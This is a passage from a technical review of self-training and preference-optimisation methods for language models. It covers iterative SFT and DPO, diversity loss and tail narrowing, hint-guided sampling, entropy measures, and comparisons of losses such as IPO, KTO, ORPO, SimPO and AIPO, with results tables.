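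All three versions raised pass@1 on every dataset. On GSM8K, iterative SFT raised LLaMA-2-7B from 41.6% to 53.9%, and the alternating version raised Mistral-7B from 61.8% to 72.8%. Scores levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. The table shows each version's best pass@1 in any round and the share of the starting model's samples that were correct.

| Model | Dataset | Correct samples at the start | Iterative SFT | Iterative DPO | Alternating |
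|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | CommonsenseQA | 83% | 72.2 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| | GSM8K | 40% | 53.9 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| | MATH | 17% | 8.1 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| | MBPP | 54% | 21.4 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 88% | 77.8 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| | GSM8K | 63% | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| | MATH | 14% | 15.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| | MBPP | 63% | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | CommonsenseQA | 83% | 78.1 | 79.0 | 80.5 |
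| | GSM8K | 80% | 69.1 | 71.0 | 73.3 |
| | MATH | 28% | 18.7 | 15.7 | 17.7 |
| | MBPP | 55% | 44.8 | 46.4 | 45.6 |

Wu and colleagues use these results to derive a rule for choosing a method. If more than half of the starting model's samples are correct, one of the versions with DPO will do best, and otherwise iterative SFT will. The rule fits 11 of the 12 rows. The exception is Mistral-7B on MATH, where only 14% of the samples were correct but the alternating version won by more than two points.

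That record is less impressive than it looks, because always choosing a version with DPO would have been right in nine rows. The rule's fit also depends on puzzling figures for MBPP. More than half of the samples were correct, but when the starting models always chose the most likely next token, they solved only 19%, 35% and 44% of the problems. If that single-attempt accuracy replaces the share of correct samples, the rule fits only eight rows. The researchers call their conclusion preliminary and say it needs more extensive experiments.

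### Problems the model could already solve

The researchers then examined what had improved, mainly with Mistral-7B. They took the test problems that a later model solved and the starting model had missed, and gave the starting model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of these problems. Wu and colleagues conclude, as the sharpening account predicts, that the rounds taught the model hardly any new problem-solving ability and mostly made it better at choosing among answers it could already produce.

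In one GSM8K problem, a person has 200 calories left for the day and a 300-gram bag of crisps with five servings of 250 calories each, and the task is to find how many grams they can eat. In an early round, Mistral-7B's first choice was 1,050 grams, because it subtracted 200 calories from the bag's 1,250 and gave the result in grams. Its samples from the early rounds already included the correct answer, 48 grams, which became its first choice in a later round.

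But allowing 64 attempts makes the test lenient. A model that succeeds in only 5% of its attempts would almost always pass, and making that model succeed reliably is a large practical gain. We learn almost nothing from the test on CommonsenseQA, because each question has five options and random guessing would almost certainly hit the right one. The results for GSM8K, MATH and MBPP are more informative, since a model is unlikely to guess those answers.

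### Less varied solutions

To measure output diversity, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each problem after every round and used three scores:

- The share of distinct word sequences, from single words to runs of five, measures variety in wording.
- The average difference between answers, after a small language model has turned each into a vector, measures variety in meaning.
- The share of distinct equations measures variety in the calculations and applies only to mathematics.

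The library problem from earlier illustrates the last score. If two solutions both calculate 35 × 4 = 140, 140 − 48 = 92 and 92 + 15 = 107, three of their six equations are distinct, so the score is 0.5. If the second solution keeps the first step but then calculates that 48 − 15 = 33 books are missing and 140 − 33 = 107, five of the six equations are distinct and the score is 0.83.

All three scores fell over the rounds, whichever training method the researchers used. Iterative DPO preserved slightly more variety in meaning than iterative SFT. The researchers scored correct and incorrect answers separately, and found that even the correct ones became more alike. The loss of variety therefore did not come only from the model making fewer kinds of mistakes, which would be desirable.

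### From GSM8K to algebra

To test transfer, Wu and colleagues gave the models trained on GSM8K algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell over the rounds with iterative SFT and with the alternating version, but rose with iterative DPO.

The researchers also compared the easiest and hardest problems. If $p_1$ and $p_5$ are the model's accuracy on levels 1 and 5, the group disparity is

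$$\text{disparity}=\frac{p_1-p_5}{p_1}$$

A model that solves 40% of the easiest problems and 10% of the hardest has a disparity of 0.75. The disparity grew with all three methods, including iterative DPO, so Wu and colleagues interpret DPO's gain as a better fit to simple problems at the expense of complex ones.

The formula doesn't support the second half of that claim. If the model in the example improves to 55% on the easiest problems and 12% on the hardest, its disparity rises to 0.78. A growing disparity shows that easy problems benefited more in relative terms, but not that the model got worse at hard ones.

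Wu and colleagues also trained a much larger model, LLaMA-2-70B, on GSM8K with the alternating version. Its solutions again became less varied, but its accuracy on MATH rose, whereas Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH algebra had fallen with the same method. The larger model's scores on GSM8K and MATH each changed by no more than about three points. The researchers suggest that transfer improves with model size, but the training also differed. They adjusted only a small set of added weights in the larger model, which may have limited the damage to its other abilities.

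### Why hard problems drop out

A loop can lose hard problems even with a perfect answer key, because it can keep only the correct solutions that the model writes. For example, a model might solve an easy problem in 90% of its attempts and a hard one in 5%. With eight attempts at each, it produces an average of 7.2 correct solutions to the easy problem and 0.4 to the hard one. There is a 66% chance that the hard problem gets no correct solution and drops out of that round's SFT data. The original dataset had one solution to each, so the new data has shifted towards problems the model already solves well.

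Unlike SFT examples, DPO pairs need an incorrect answer as well as a correct one. Problems that the model always solves or never solves therefore provide no pairs. This concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, which may be one reason iterative DPO did better on MATH algebra than iterative SFT.

Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, call the loss of rare and difficult cases "tail narrowing" and found it in the training data from repeated rounds of SFT. Hard problems made up a smaller share of the model's accepted solutions than of the original MATH training set, and the solutions were generally shorter and more predictably worded.

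The harm from this depended on the number of attempts. With only one or two attempts per GSM8K problem, three of the four models tested ended up worse than after SFT on the original data. With more attempts, the models stopped improving after the third round. The researchers then added a correct solution from the dataset for each problem the model had failed to solve. This raised scores across the models and numbers of attempts, which suggests that the missing problems had limited improvement. But the added solutions also gave the models new training material from outside, so they did more than restore the missing problems.

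### Sampling with hints

A loop can recover hard problems by giving the model many more attempts at them, but most of those attempts fail. Ding and colleagues instead give the model a hint. Their method, Guided Self-Improvement, treats a problem as hard if fewer than half of the model's eight attempts succeed. The model then makes up to eight more attempts with one of four kinds of help:

- the correct final answer
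- the dataset's full worked solution
- comments on a failed attempt from the much larger Llama3-70B-Instruct
- the opening steps of the worked solution, with more steps after each failure

SFT then trains the model on the correct solutions without the hints. Each round starts from the original pre-trained model, so only the data carry over between rounds.

The researchers trained on GSM8K, MATH and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra questions) and also tested on three other mathematics datasets. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B. The unguided versions allow up to 64 or 128 attempts at hard problems without hints.

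| Training data | Attempts (thousands) | Training problems solved | Average on trained datasets | Average on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original solutions | none | not applicable | 37.3 | 38.7 |
| eight attempts per problem | 240 | 68.6% | 36.9 | 39.1 |
| unguided, up to 64 | 850 | 86.4% | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| unguided, up to 128 | 1,260 | 88.7% | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| final answer as hint | 310 | 98.5% | 38.7 | 40.2 |
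| full solution as hint | 290 | 99.8% | 39.1 | 41.1 |
| comments from 70B model | 310 | 97.3% | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| opening steps as hint | 320 | 90.2% | 41.6 | 41.3 |

All four kinds of hint gave better averages than the unguided versions, with about a quarter as many attempts as the 128-attempt version. Hints that gave the opening steps worked best for Llama3-8B, although hints that gave the full solution let it solve nearly every training problem. Models tended to skip steps when shown a full solution, which may have made their own solutions worse training data. The number of problems a loop solves is therefore an incomplete measure of the quality of its data.

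The pattern was similar for the other models. Ordinary self-training lowered Mistral-7B's average on the trained datasets from 28.3 to 25.2, while using opening steps as hints raised it to 31.2. But every kind of hint comes from a known answer, a worked solution or a stronger model, so the method can't help a self-training loop that has none of these.

### Known answers and imperfect judges

An experiment by Song and colleagues seems to contradict the finding that variety falls even with known answers. They ran a loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5-7B and measured pass@N for different numbers of attempts. When the model judged its own answers, pass@N rose over the rounds for small N but fell for large N. The model had become more reliable on many problems but had stopped solving others that it used to solve occasionally.

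Song and colleagues then changed only the verifier. Pass@N no longer fell for large N when they checked solutions against the known answers, but it fell again when Qwen-1.5-72B was the judge. They explain that even a strong judge accepts some wrong answers, and training then makes the model concentrate on them. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 2% of the time, a judge that accepts both will add 30 wrong solutions to the training data for every right one. Further training can make the right answer too rare to find. Checking against the known answer prevents this by removing all of the wrong solutions.

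The results are compatible because pass@N doesn't measure how much correct solutions differ. A model might solve a problem by either of two methods, each with a probability of 0.3. If training makes it use only one, with a probability of 0.6, its chance of success in any number of attempts is unchanged, but its correct solutions become more alike. Wu and colleagues would record a loss of variety, but Song and colleagues would not. Known answers can therefore preserve a model's ability to reach the right answer without preserving its range of methods.

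It is uncertain how far this protection extends. Qwen-1.5-7B already solved about half of the GSM8K problems, so there were relatively few that it almost never solved. On a harder dataset, more problems would have no correct solutions to train on, and tail narrowing could do more harm.

### Measuring variety

A single diversity score can also be misleading. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on its own unfiltered text for nine rounds. In samples of 13,000 words, the final model used 24% fewer distinct words than the original but used them more evenly, so its text scored as more varied on one common measure.

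The measures in the study belong to a single family, the Rényi entropies. If $p_i$ is the share of a text that consists of word $i$, the entropy of order $\alpha$ is

$$H_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}$$

At order 0, Rényi entropy is the logarithm of the number of distinct words. At order 2, it is called collision entropy and depends on the chance that two randomly chosen words are the same. Higher orders give more weight to common words. A text with four distinct words in shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% has an entropy of 2 bits at order 0 and 0.94 bits at order 2. If one of the rare words disappears and the remaining three words become equally common, both entropies become 1.58 bits, so variety falls by the first measure but rises by the second. In the experiment, collision entropy rose by 0.91 bits.

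The direction of change depended on the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens rarer when it is below 1 and more common when it is above 1. Srivastava found that the measure based only on the most common word began to rise at a temperature of 0.93, but the number of distinct words began to rise only at 1.04. Between these temperatures, a researcher could report a gain or a loss depending on the measure chosen. Neither result would reliably show whether the model had been damaged, because training on human text sometimes produced the same split while the model's predictions improved. Srivastava recommends reporting diversity at several orders for texts of equal length, along with a separate measure of quality.

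These results also suggest that sampling is one cause of the loss of variety. Wu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.75 and excluded the least likely tokens. In Srivastava's experiments, every measure of variety fell at a temperature of 0.70, even without that exclusion.

The effect compounds over rounds. At a point in a solution where two next tokens are equally good, a model might give one a probability of 60% and the other 40%. At a temperature of 0.75, it samples the more likely one 63% of the time. If each round samples in the same way and training reproduces the sampled proportions exactly, that share reaches 78% after four rounds. One way of writing the solution has become much rarer, even though no answer has been rejected. The sampler may explain part of the loss that Wu and colleagues found, at least for iterative SFT, although GPT-2 continuing novels is a very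 different case from a larger model solving mathematics problems.

Software can cause a similar loss. Srivastava cites Liu and Han, who traced a rapid collapse in vocabulary to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Their setup reused the same random numbers across requests and rounds, and the rapid collapse disappeared when they changed the random seeds.

### Formal Disco: selecting rare programs

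A loop can also select for variety directly. *FORMAL DISCO* (Poesia, Henniger and colleagues, 2026) did this for programs that come with a specification and a machine-checkable proof that the program meets it. It used language-model workers with different jobs. One sketches a program, another repairs errors, and a third extends programs that work. A verifier checks each result. Two Claude models produced the first data. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B then took over, training after each run on successful examples from all runs so far.

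If success were the only criterion, the workers could do well by writing trivial programs. The researchers therefore favoured rare ones. For a feature $f$, such as the arrangement of loops, the surprisal of a program $p$ is

$$S_f(p)=-\log P_f\big(f(p)\big)$$

where $P_f$ is the share of programs in the collection with the same value for that feature. If 900 out of 1,000 programs have a single loop and 10 have three nested loops, the surprisal is 0.1 for the common kind and 4.6 for the rare kind. The average surprisal of all programs is the entropy of the collection. A program ranks high if it is rare on at least one of four features: the arrangement of loops, the number of logical annotations, and the lengths of methods and of proofs. Only the top third of successful examples go into training.

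Variety on the four features generally rose from round to round in all three programming languages tested. Qwen's last collection was more varied than Claude's on every feature except the length of proofs in Verus, a system for verifying Rust programs. Qwen also improved at the three jobs, so it didn't gain variety by giving up accuracy.

The results show that repeated self-training doesn't have to reduce variety, but the gain in variety was in the features that the selection rewarded. The researchers also measured something they had not selected for, the structure of logical annotations in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs. By that measure, human-written programs were the most varied, and Claude's remained more varied than Qwen's.

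The range of topics also depended on outside material. The worker that sketches programs receives a description of a random software project and excerpts from the language's manual. In a separate test with Claude Opus 4.5, removing the project descriptions reduced the entropy of the words used in names from 8.1 to 5.9 bits. Without the descriptions, the programs were mostly about textbook topics such as stacks and reversing lists. Including the descriptions also raised the share of attempts that produced a verified program from 12.8% to 23.0%.

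Training on the finished collections helped with programs written by people. On the VerusBench test, where Qwen had to add the annotations that a verifier needs, its single-attempt success rose from 8.7% to 43.0%. Training on SAFE, an existing dataset, gave a similar 40.9%. With 32 attempts, the model trained on Formal Disco data reached 59.1% and the one trained on SAFE reached 51%. Poesia and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the Formal Disco model's attempts were more diverse. But the datasets differ in other ways, and no ablation removed the preference for rare programs, so it's unclear how much the added variety contributed to these gains.

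### Whether lost variety causes lost transfer

Wu and colleagues suggest that the loss of varied solutions may be what limits transfer. This is plausible because a model with several ways of solving a problem has alternatives when an unfamiliar problem rules out its usual one. But in their own results, transfer improved while variety fell for Mistral-7B under iterative DPO and for LLaMA-2-70B under the alternating version, so lost variety is not enough to cause lost transfer. The two could also share a cause, since each further round on GSM8K may both standardise a model's solutions and move it away from what it learned in pre-training.

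The guided-sampling experiments allow a closer comparison, at least for variety in the problems a loop covers. Allowing up to 128 unguided attempts and giving hints with opening steps led the loop to solve shares of the training problems that differed by less than two points for each of the four models. The table shows how much each method changed the averages compared with the ordinary loop of eight attempts.

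| Model | Unguided, trained datasets | Unguided, other datasets | Opening steps, trained datasets | Opening steps, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | +2.3 | −0.2 | +4.4 | +2.3 |
| Llama3-8B | +0.7 | +0.2 | +4.8 | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | +0.2 | −0.9 | +2.8 | +2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | +3.1 | +1.9 | +6.0 | +3.3 |

Recovering hard problems without hints raised the average score on the trained datasets for every model, but it clearly helped on the other datasets only for Mistral-7B. When the hints were the opening steps of a solution, all four models improved on both groups of datasets. Covering more of the training problems therefore doesn't seem to be enough to improve transfer. Ding and colleagues credit the variety of reasoning that comes from starting at different points in a solution. But the hints also contain parts of human solutions, which could improve the training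 data without making it more varied.

The broader transfer with ReGenesis is ambiguous for the same reason, because people wrote its guidelines. To isolate the effect of variety, an experiment would have to train models on the same problems, with equal numbers of correct solutions of similar length and quality, and change only how much those solutions differ.

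## Preference algorithms compared on self-generated pairs

Most of the loops described so far that train on preference pairs use DPO, but SynPO used SimPO, one of many losses proposed as improvements on DPO. A better loss might train a better model from the same self-generated pairs. Several studies have compared these losses, although in some of them the pairs came from a source other than the model being trained.

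### What IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO change

DPO widens the gap $\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)$ between the chosen and the rejected answer, where $\Delta(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model. The loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that DPO tends to overfit when preferences are deterministic, meaning that one answer always wins. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a target for the gap instead:

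$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

If the gap grows beyond $1/(2\tau)$, the loss rises again, so the model has no reason to keep pushing the two answers apart.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) does without pairs. It needs only single answers with a label of good or bad, which are easier to collect:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta(y)-z)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z-\Delta(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

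Here $z$ is the model's average KL divergence from the reference model, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the desirable and undesirable answers. KTO can learn from problems that the model always solves or always fails, whereas DPO needs both a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in one stage and needs no reference model. Let $p(y)$ be the average probability per token, calculated as a geometric mean. The loss is

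$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log p(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\Big)$$

The first term is SFT on the chosen answer, and the second compares the odds of the two answers.

SimPO also removes the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, observed that DPO rewards an answer for becoming more likely than it was, whereas a model writes text according to how likely it is now. Their loss uses an answer's current log-probability divided by its number of tokens, which equals $\log p(y)$ in the notation of the ORPO loss:

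$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log p(y_w)-\log p(y_l)]-\gamma\big)$$

Dividing by the number of tokens stops length from distorting the comparison, and the margin $\gamma$ requires the chosen answer to score clearly higher than the rejected one. With a pre-trained Mistral-7B, SimPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.8% without the margin and 11.9% without the division by length. Training also took about 20% less time than with a standard version of DPO.

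The library pair from earlier shows how differently the losses can treat the same answers. Suppose that the chosen solution has 40 tokens and the rejected one 25. During training, the log-probability of the chosen solution rises from −43 to −40, and that of the rejected one falls from −15 to −20. The gap is 8, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the DPO loss is 0.37, and DPO treats the pair as correctly ranked. But the log-probability per token is −1.0 for the chosen solution and −0.8 for the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1, the SimPO loss is

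$$-\log\sigma\big(2(-1.0)-2(-0.8)-1\big)=-\log\sigma(-1.4)\approx 1.62$$

SimPO therefore still updates the model strongly on this pair. IPO with $\tau$ at 0.1 has a target gap of 5, so it would instead narrow the gap from 8. DPO and SimPO often disagree in practice. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO ranked correctly, the rejected answer was still more likely per token.

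### Near-identical pairs and growing answers

When one model writes both answers to an instruction, the answers tend to be alike. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, measured this by comparing pairs from UltraFeedback, whose answers come from several models, with pairs written by Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct to compute the log-probabilities of the answers in both sets.

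| Source of pairs | Similarity of the two answers | Log-probability per token, chosen | Log-probability per token, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.64 | −1.140 | −1.927 |
| the model itself | 0.86 | −0.268 | −0.271 |

Similar answers are harder to rank, so wrong labels are more likely. Training on similar answers is also more delicate, because DPO has to raise the probability of one text while lowering that of a nearly identical one. In mathematics, a single token can separate "2 + 2 = 4" from "2 + 2 = 5". Meng and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, in such cases, the gap between the two answers' probabilities can widen without the chosen answer becoming more likely.

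The other problem with self-generated pairs is that answers get longer. After one round of DPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers averaged 1,623 characters when it was trained on UltraFeedback's answers and 2,198 when it was trained on its own answers to the same instructions. A small reward model, PairRM, chose the better and worse answers in both cases. The self-generated pairs still gave the better model, with a length-controlled win rate of 23.7% compared with 20.8%. Further rounds improved the scores but made the answers even longer, much as they did with Self-Rewarding.

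Shen and colleagues suspect that the DPO loss is partly responsible. They think that forcing a model to separate two similar and very probable answers produces excessively large updates, which push it towards long, less informative text, but they did not test each step of this explanation. PairRM may also favour longer answers, in which case the labels would be partly responsible for the lengthening.

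### AIPO: giving more weight to agreed pairs

The remedy in *AIPO* changes how much each pair counts. (The last three letters stand for "iterative preference optimisation" and have nothing to do with the IPO loss.) Let $s_\theta$ be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one under the model in training, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. DPO can then be written as $-\log\sigma(\beta(s_\theta-s_{\text{ref}}))$, and AIPO replaces it with

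$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AIPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_\theta-(1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{ref}})\big)-\frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The loss requires a wider gap when the reference model already assigns the chosen answer a higher probability, in line with the label, and a smaller gap when it favours the rejected answer, which limits the harm from doubtful labels. The last term is SFT on the chosen answer, which Shen and colleagues added because the modified DPO term alone lowered the probability of both answers.

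The adjustment is small. With $\alpha$ at 0.05 and $\beta$ at 0.1, an $s_{\text{ref}}$ of 20 raises the pair's initial weight in the gradient from 0.50 to about 0.52, and an $s_{\text{ref}}$ of −20 lowers it to about 0.48. The adjustment also works partly as a length penalty. Long answers usually have lower total log-probabilities, so a pair tends to count for less when the chosen answer is the longer one.

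In each round of the full method, the model writes new instructions as in Self-Instruct and answers each several times, and PairRM picks the preference pairs from those answers. The researchers used this method to compare five losses on Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, a 12-billion-parameter model, and tuned the settings for each. SimPO's scores rose quickly, but its answers became much longer than with any other loss. SimPO's division by length was evidently not enough to control length over repeated rounds. At equal answer lengths, AIPO scored best.

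AIPO also achieved higher length-controlled win rates than those published for SPPO, another iterative method that uses PairRM. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AIPO scored 46.2% and SPPO 38.8%; with Mistral-7B-Instruct, the scores were 29.6% and 28.5%. These comparisons are less controlled, because AIPO used newly generated instructions and SPPO did not. The researchers also reported whichever round scored highest on Arena-Hard, where the two Llama models were almost level. They tested only conversational tasks, so AIPO's effect on mathematics and factual knowledge is unknown.

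Their experiments suggest that the labeller matters. Training on pairs of Mistral-7B-Instruct's own answers gave a win rate of 23.9% when PairRM ranked the answers, 21.0% when the model graded them itself, and 20.5% when the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct judged them.

### SimPO's lead in conversation and losses on GSM8K

Meng and colleagues made the broadest comparison on self-generated answers. In a single round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each UltraFeedback instruction five times, and a reward model picked the best and worst answers. The researchers first used PairRM as the reward model, then repeated the experiment with ArmoRM, a stronger one. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and accuracy on GSM8K.

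| Loss | Win rate, PairRM labels | GSM8K, PairRM labels | Win rate, ArmoRM labels | GSM8K, ArmoRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (initial model) | 26.0 | 68.7 | 26.0 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 49.8 | 48.2 | 54.5 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 58.2 | 46.8 | 56.3 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 57.0 | 34.1 | 66.4 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 64.6 | 38.1 | 66.7 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 50.7 | 53.7 | 55.7 |

SimPO had the highest win rate with both labellers, followed by DPO. The order was almost reversed on GSM8K, where every loss function lowered the score and DPO and SimPO lowered it most. The training data were mostly conversational and the models got worse at mathematics, so the narrowing ran in the opposite direction from that in GSM8K-based loops.

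Better preference labels improved results more than a better loss function did. Replacing PairRM with ArmoRM as the labeller raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 7.9 points, while keeping PairRM and replacing DPO with SimPO raised it by 4.4. Meng and colleagues conclude that the differences between algorithms are less pronounced with strong models and good data. The ordinary win rate fits this conclusion, since DPO and SimPO tied at 47.5% with ArmoRM, but SimPO's lead in the length-controlled win rate grew slightly, from 4.4 to 5.5 points.

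The pattern on GSM8K also depends on the model. With Mistral-7B-Instruct and PairRM labels, SimPO again had the highest win rate (32.1%, compared with 26.8% for DPO). But DPO left the GSM8K score almost unchanged at 40.3%, while ORPO lowered it to 36.9% and SimPO to 35.3%.

Some of SimPO's advantage may come from more extensive tuning. The researchers searched learning rates for every method, but they tried up to 12 combinations of SimPO's two settings and only three values of $\beta$ for DPO. They also found that a higher learning rate made Llama-3-8B-Instruct better at conversation and worse at GSM8K and MMLU. Two losses can therefore give different results just because one has changed the model more.

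A modification that helps on one dataset can hurt on another. Dividing DPO's rewards by answer length raised its win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% on UltraFeedback's own answers, which had a strong length bias. It lowered the rate from 26.8% to 21.7% on answers that Mistral-7B-Instruct had written, where the chosen and rejected answers were already of similar length.

### Adding SFT to DPO

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) developed another variant in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. It applies DPO over repeated rounds to competing step-by-step solutions, and adds SFT on the chosen solution:

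$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The added term directly rewards the model for producing the chosen solution, which DPO on its own can make less likely.

Whether adding an SFT term helps seems to depend on the task. In the experiments on Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, Shen and colleagues found that adding the term to DPO only marginally changed conversational scores. When Meng and colleagues added one to SimPO, with ArmoRM labels, the win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, but the GSM8K score rose from 55.7% to 64.1%. The term can evidently protect mathematical ability even when the training pairs cover other subjects. But it doesn't always do so, since ORPO contains a similar term and still lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score.

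### PORT: pairs from corrupted digits

*PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) directly compares losses on mathematics. The chosen answers are steps from GSM8K's human-written solutions. To make a rejected answer, a program replaces every digit in a step with a random one. For example, "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May" becomes "Natalia sold 32/4 = 19 clips in May". The model being trained wrote neither answer, so these pairs are not self-generated, but as in self-generated pairs, the two answers are almost identical.

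The researchers trained Falcon2-11B, a pre-trained model, with SFT on the human steps and then with each loss on the pairs.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 54.66 |
| SFT | 55.43 |
| DPO | 58.91 |
| IPO | 56.40 |
| ORPO | 55.42 |
| KTO | 54.59 |

DPO solved 33 more of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems than IPO and 57 more than KTO. But the researchers chose the settings by accuracy on these same problems, so the scores are probably too high. They also tuned DPO more thoroughly. For IPO and KTO, they reused DPO's learning rate and number of training passes and varied only the main setting. ORPO's best learning rate was 1/800 of DPO's, so ORPO probably changed the model very little. Elsewhere, the paper gives DPO's score as 58.30 for what appears to be the same experiment.

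The choice of rejected answers made about as much difference as the choice of loss. A new round of DPO reached only 55.65 when the DPO-trained Falcon2-11B wrote the rejected steps and the program then corrupted their digits. Rejected steps from the much smaller Gemma-2B-it gave 53.68, slightly below the untrained model. Randomly changing digits produces unrealistic mistakes but reliably makes a step wrong, whereas a model asked for the next step may write a correct one.

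Lahlou and colleagues tested only one preference algorithm, DPO, for transfer to other tasks. Accuracy rose from 31.5% to 35.0% on AQuA, a gain of nine problems out of 254, and from 16.7% to 18.7% on a task of joining the last letters of words. It stayed the same on ARC-Challenge. SFT alone slightly lowered the AQuA and ARC scores. These results suggest that DPO on GSM8K steps doesn't necessarily narrow a model, but they can't show whether IPO, KTO or ORPO would transfer better or worse.

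### DPO and BoNBoN on code

Programs are easier to label because a computer can run them. Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, used this to build a separate set of pairs for each of ten models (five pre-trained models and their instruction-tuned versions). Each model wrote programming tasks inspired by existing code and then several solutions to each. Each pair used a solution that passed when run as the chosen answer and one that failed as the rejected answer. This produced about 33,000 to 70,000 pairs per model.

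The researchers first trained each model with SFT on the chosen solutions, then with DPO or BoNBoN. BoNBoN trains a model to imitate the best of several samples, so that users get the benefit of sampling many answers while generating only one. It combines SFT on the best answer with a loss that contrasts the best and the worst. The pairs here distinguished only passing from failing solutions, so BoNBoN may not have had the fine-grained ranking it was designed for. The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval for six of the models.

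| Model | Before | After SFT | After DPO | After BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 37.2 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 51.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 61.0 | 57.9 | 56.1 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 72.0 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 85.4 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 46.3 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct | 72.0 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 69.5 |

DPO scored higher than BoNBoN for seven of the ten models and lower for two, but the scores never differed by more than six of the 164 problems. On MBPP, DPO was ahead for four models, BoNBoN for three, and the two tied for the rest.

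The starting model mattered far more than the preference algorithm. Llama-3-8B gained 16 points with DPO, over half of them from the SFT stage, but still scored below the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself got worse with both methods, even though the labels came from running programs it had written.

Sivapiran and Uddin also built pairs for code quality, such as readability and style, and had a language model rate the results out of ten. For pre-trained models, BoNBoN gave the highest score in 76.7% of comparisons and DPO in 10.0%, but all of these models averaged below 2. For the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, DPO had the higher average. All the tests involved programming, so they don't show whether either method damaged other abilities.

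### Preference training under domain shift

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) mainly studied transfer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on one domain and tested them on another. The shifts were from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from refusing requests about cybercrime to refusing requests about violence.

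The study compared SFT with DPO, KTO, ORPO and two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, which train on answers from the current model. It also compared ways of adapting to the new domain. One was to include data from that domain, such as news articles and summaries, in the SFT stage. Another, pseudo-labelling, was to create preference pairs for the new domain. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the chosen answers, and the dataset's original answers became the rejected ones.

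The pairs came either from existing datasets with human preferences or from the 70-billion-parameter model, and none were self-generated. Only PPO and GRPO used the trained model's own answers, and a reward model trained on the pairs scored those answers.

The table shows some of the summarisation results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each score is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5-nano preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

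| Training data | Method | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Reddit | DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| Reddit | PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| Reddit | GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| pseudo-labelled news | SFT | 95.7 | 83.4 |
| pseudo-labelled news | DPO | 95.8 | 78.5 |
| pseudo-labelled news | KTO | 95.4 | 83.0 |
| pseudo-labelled news | ORPO | 96.8 | 82.4 |

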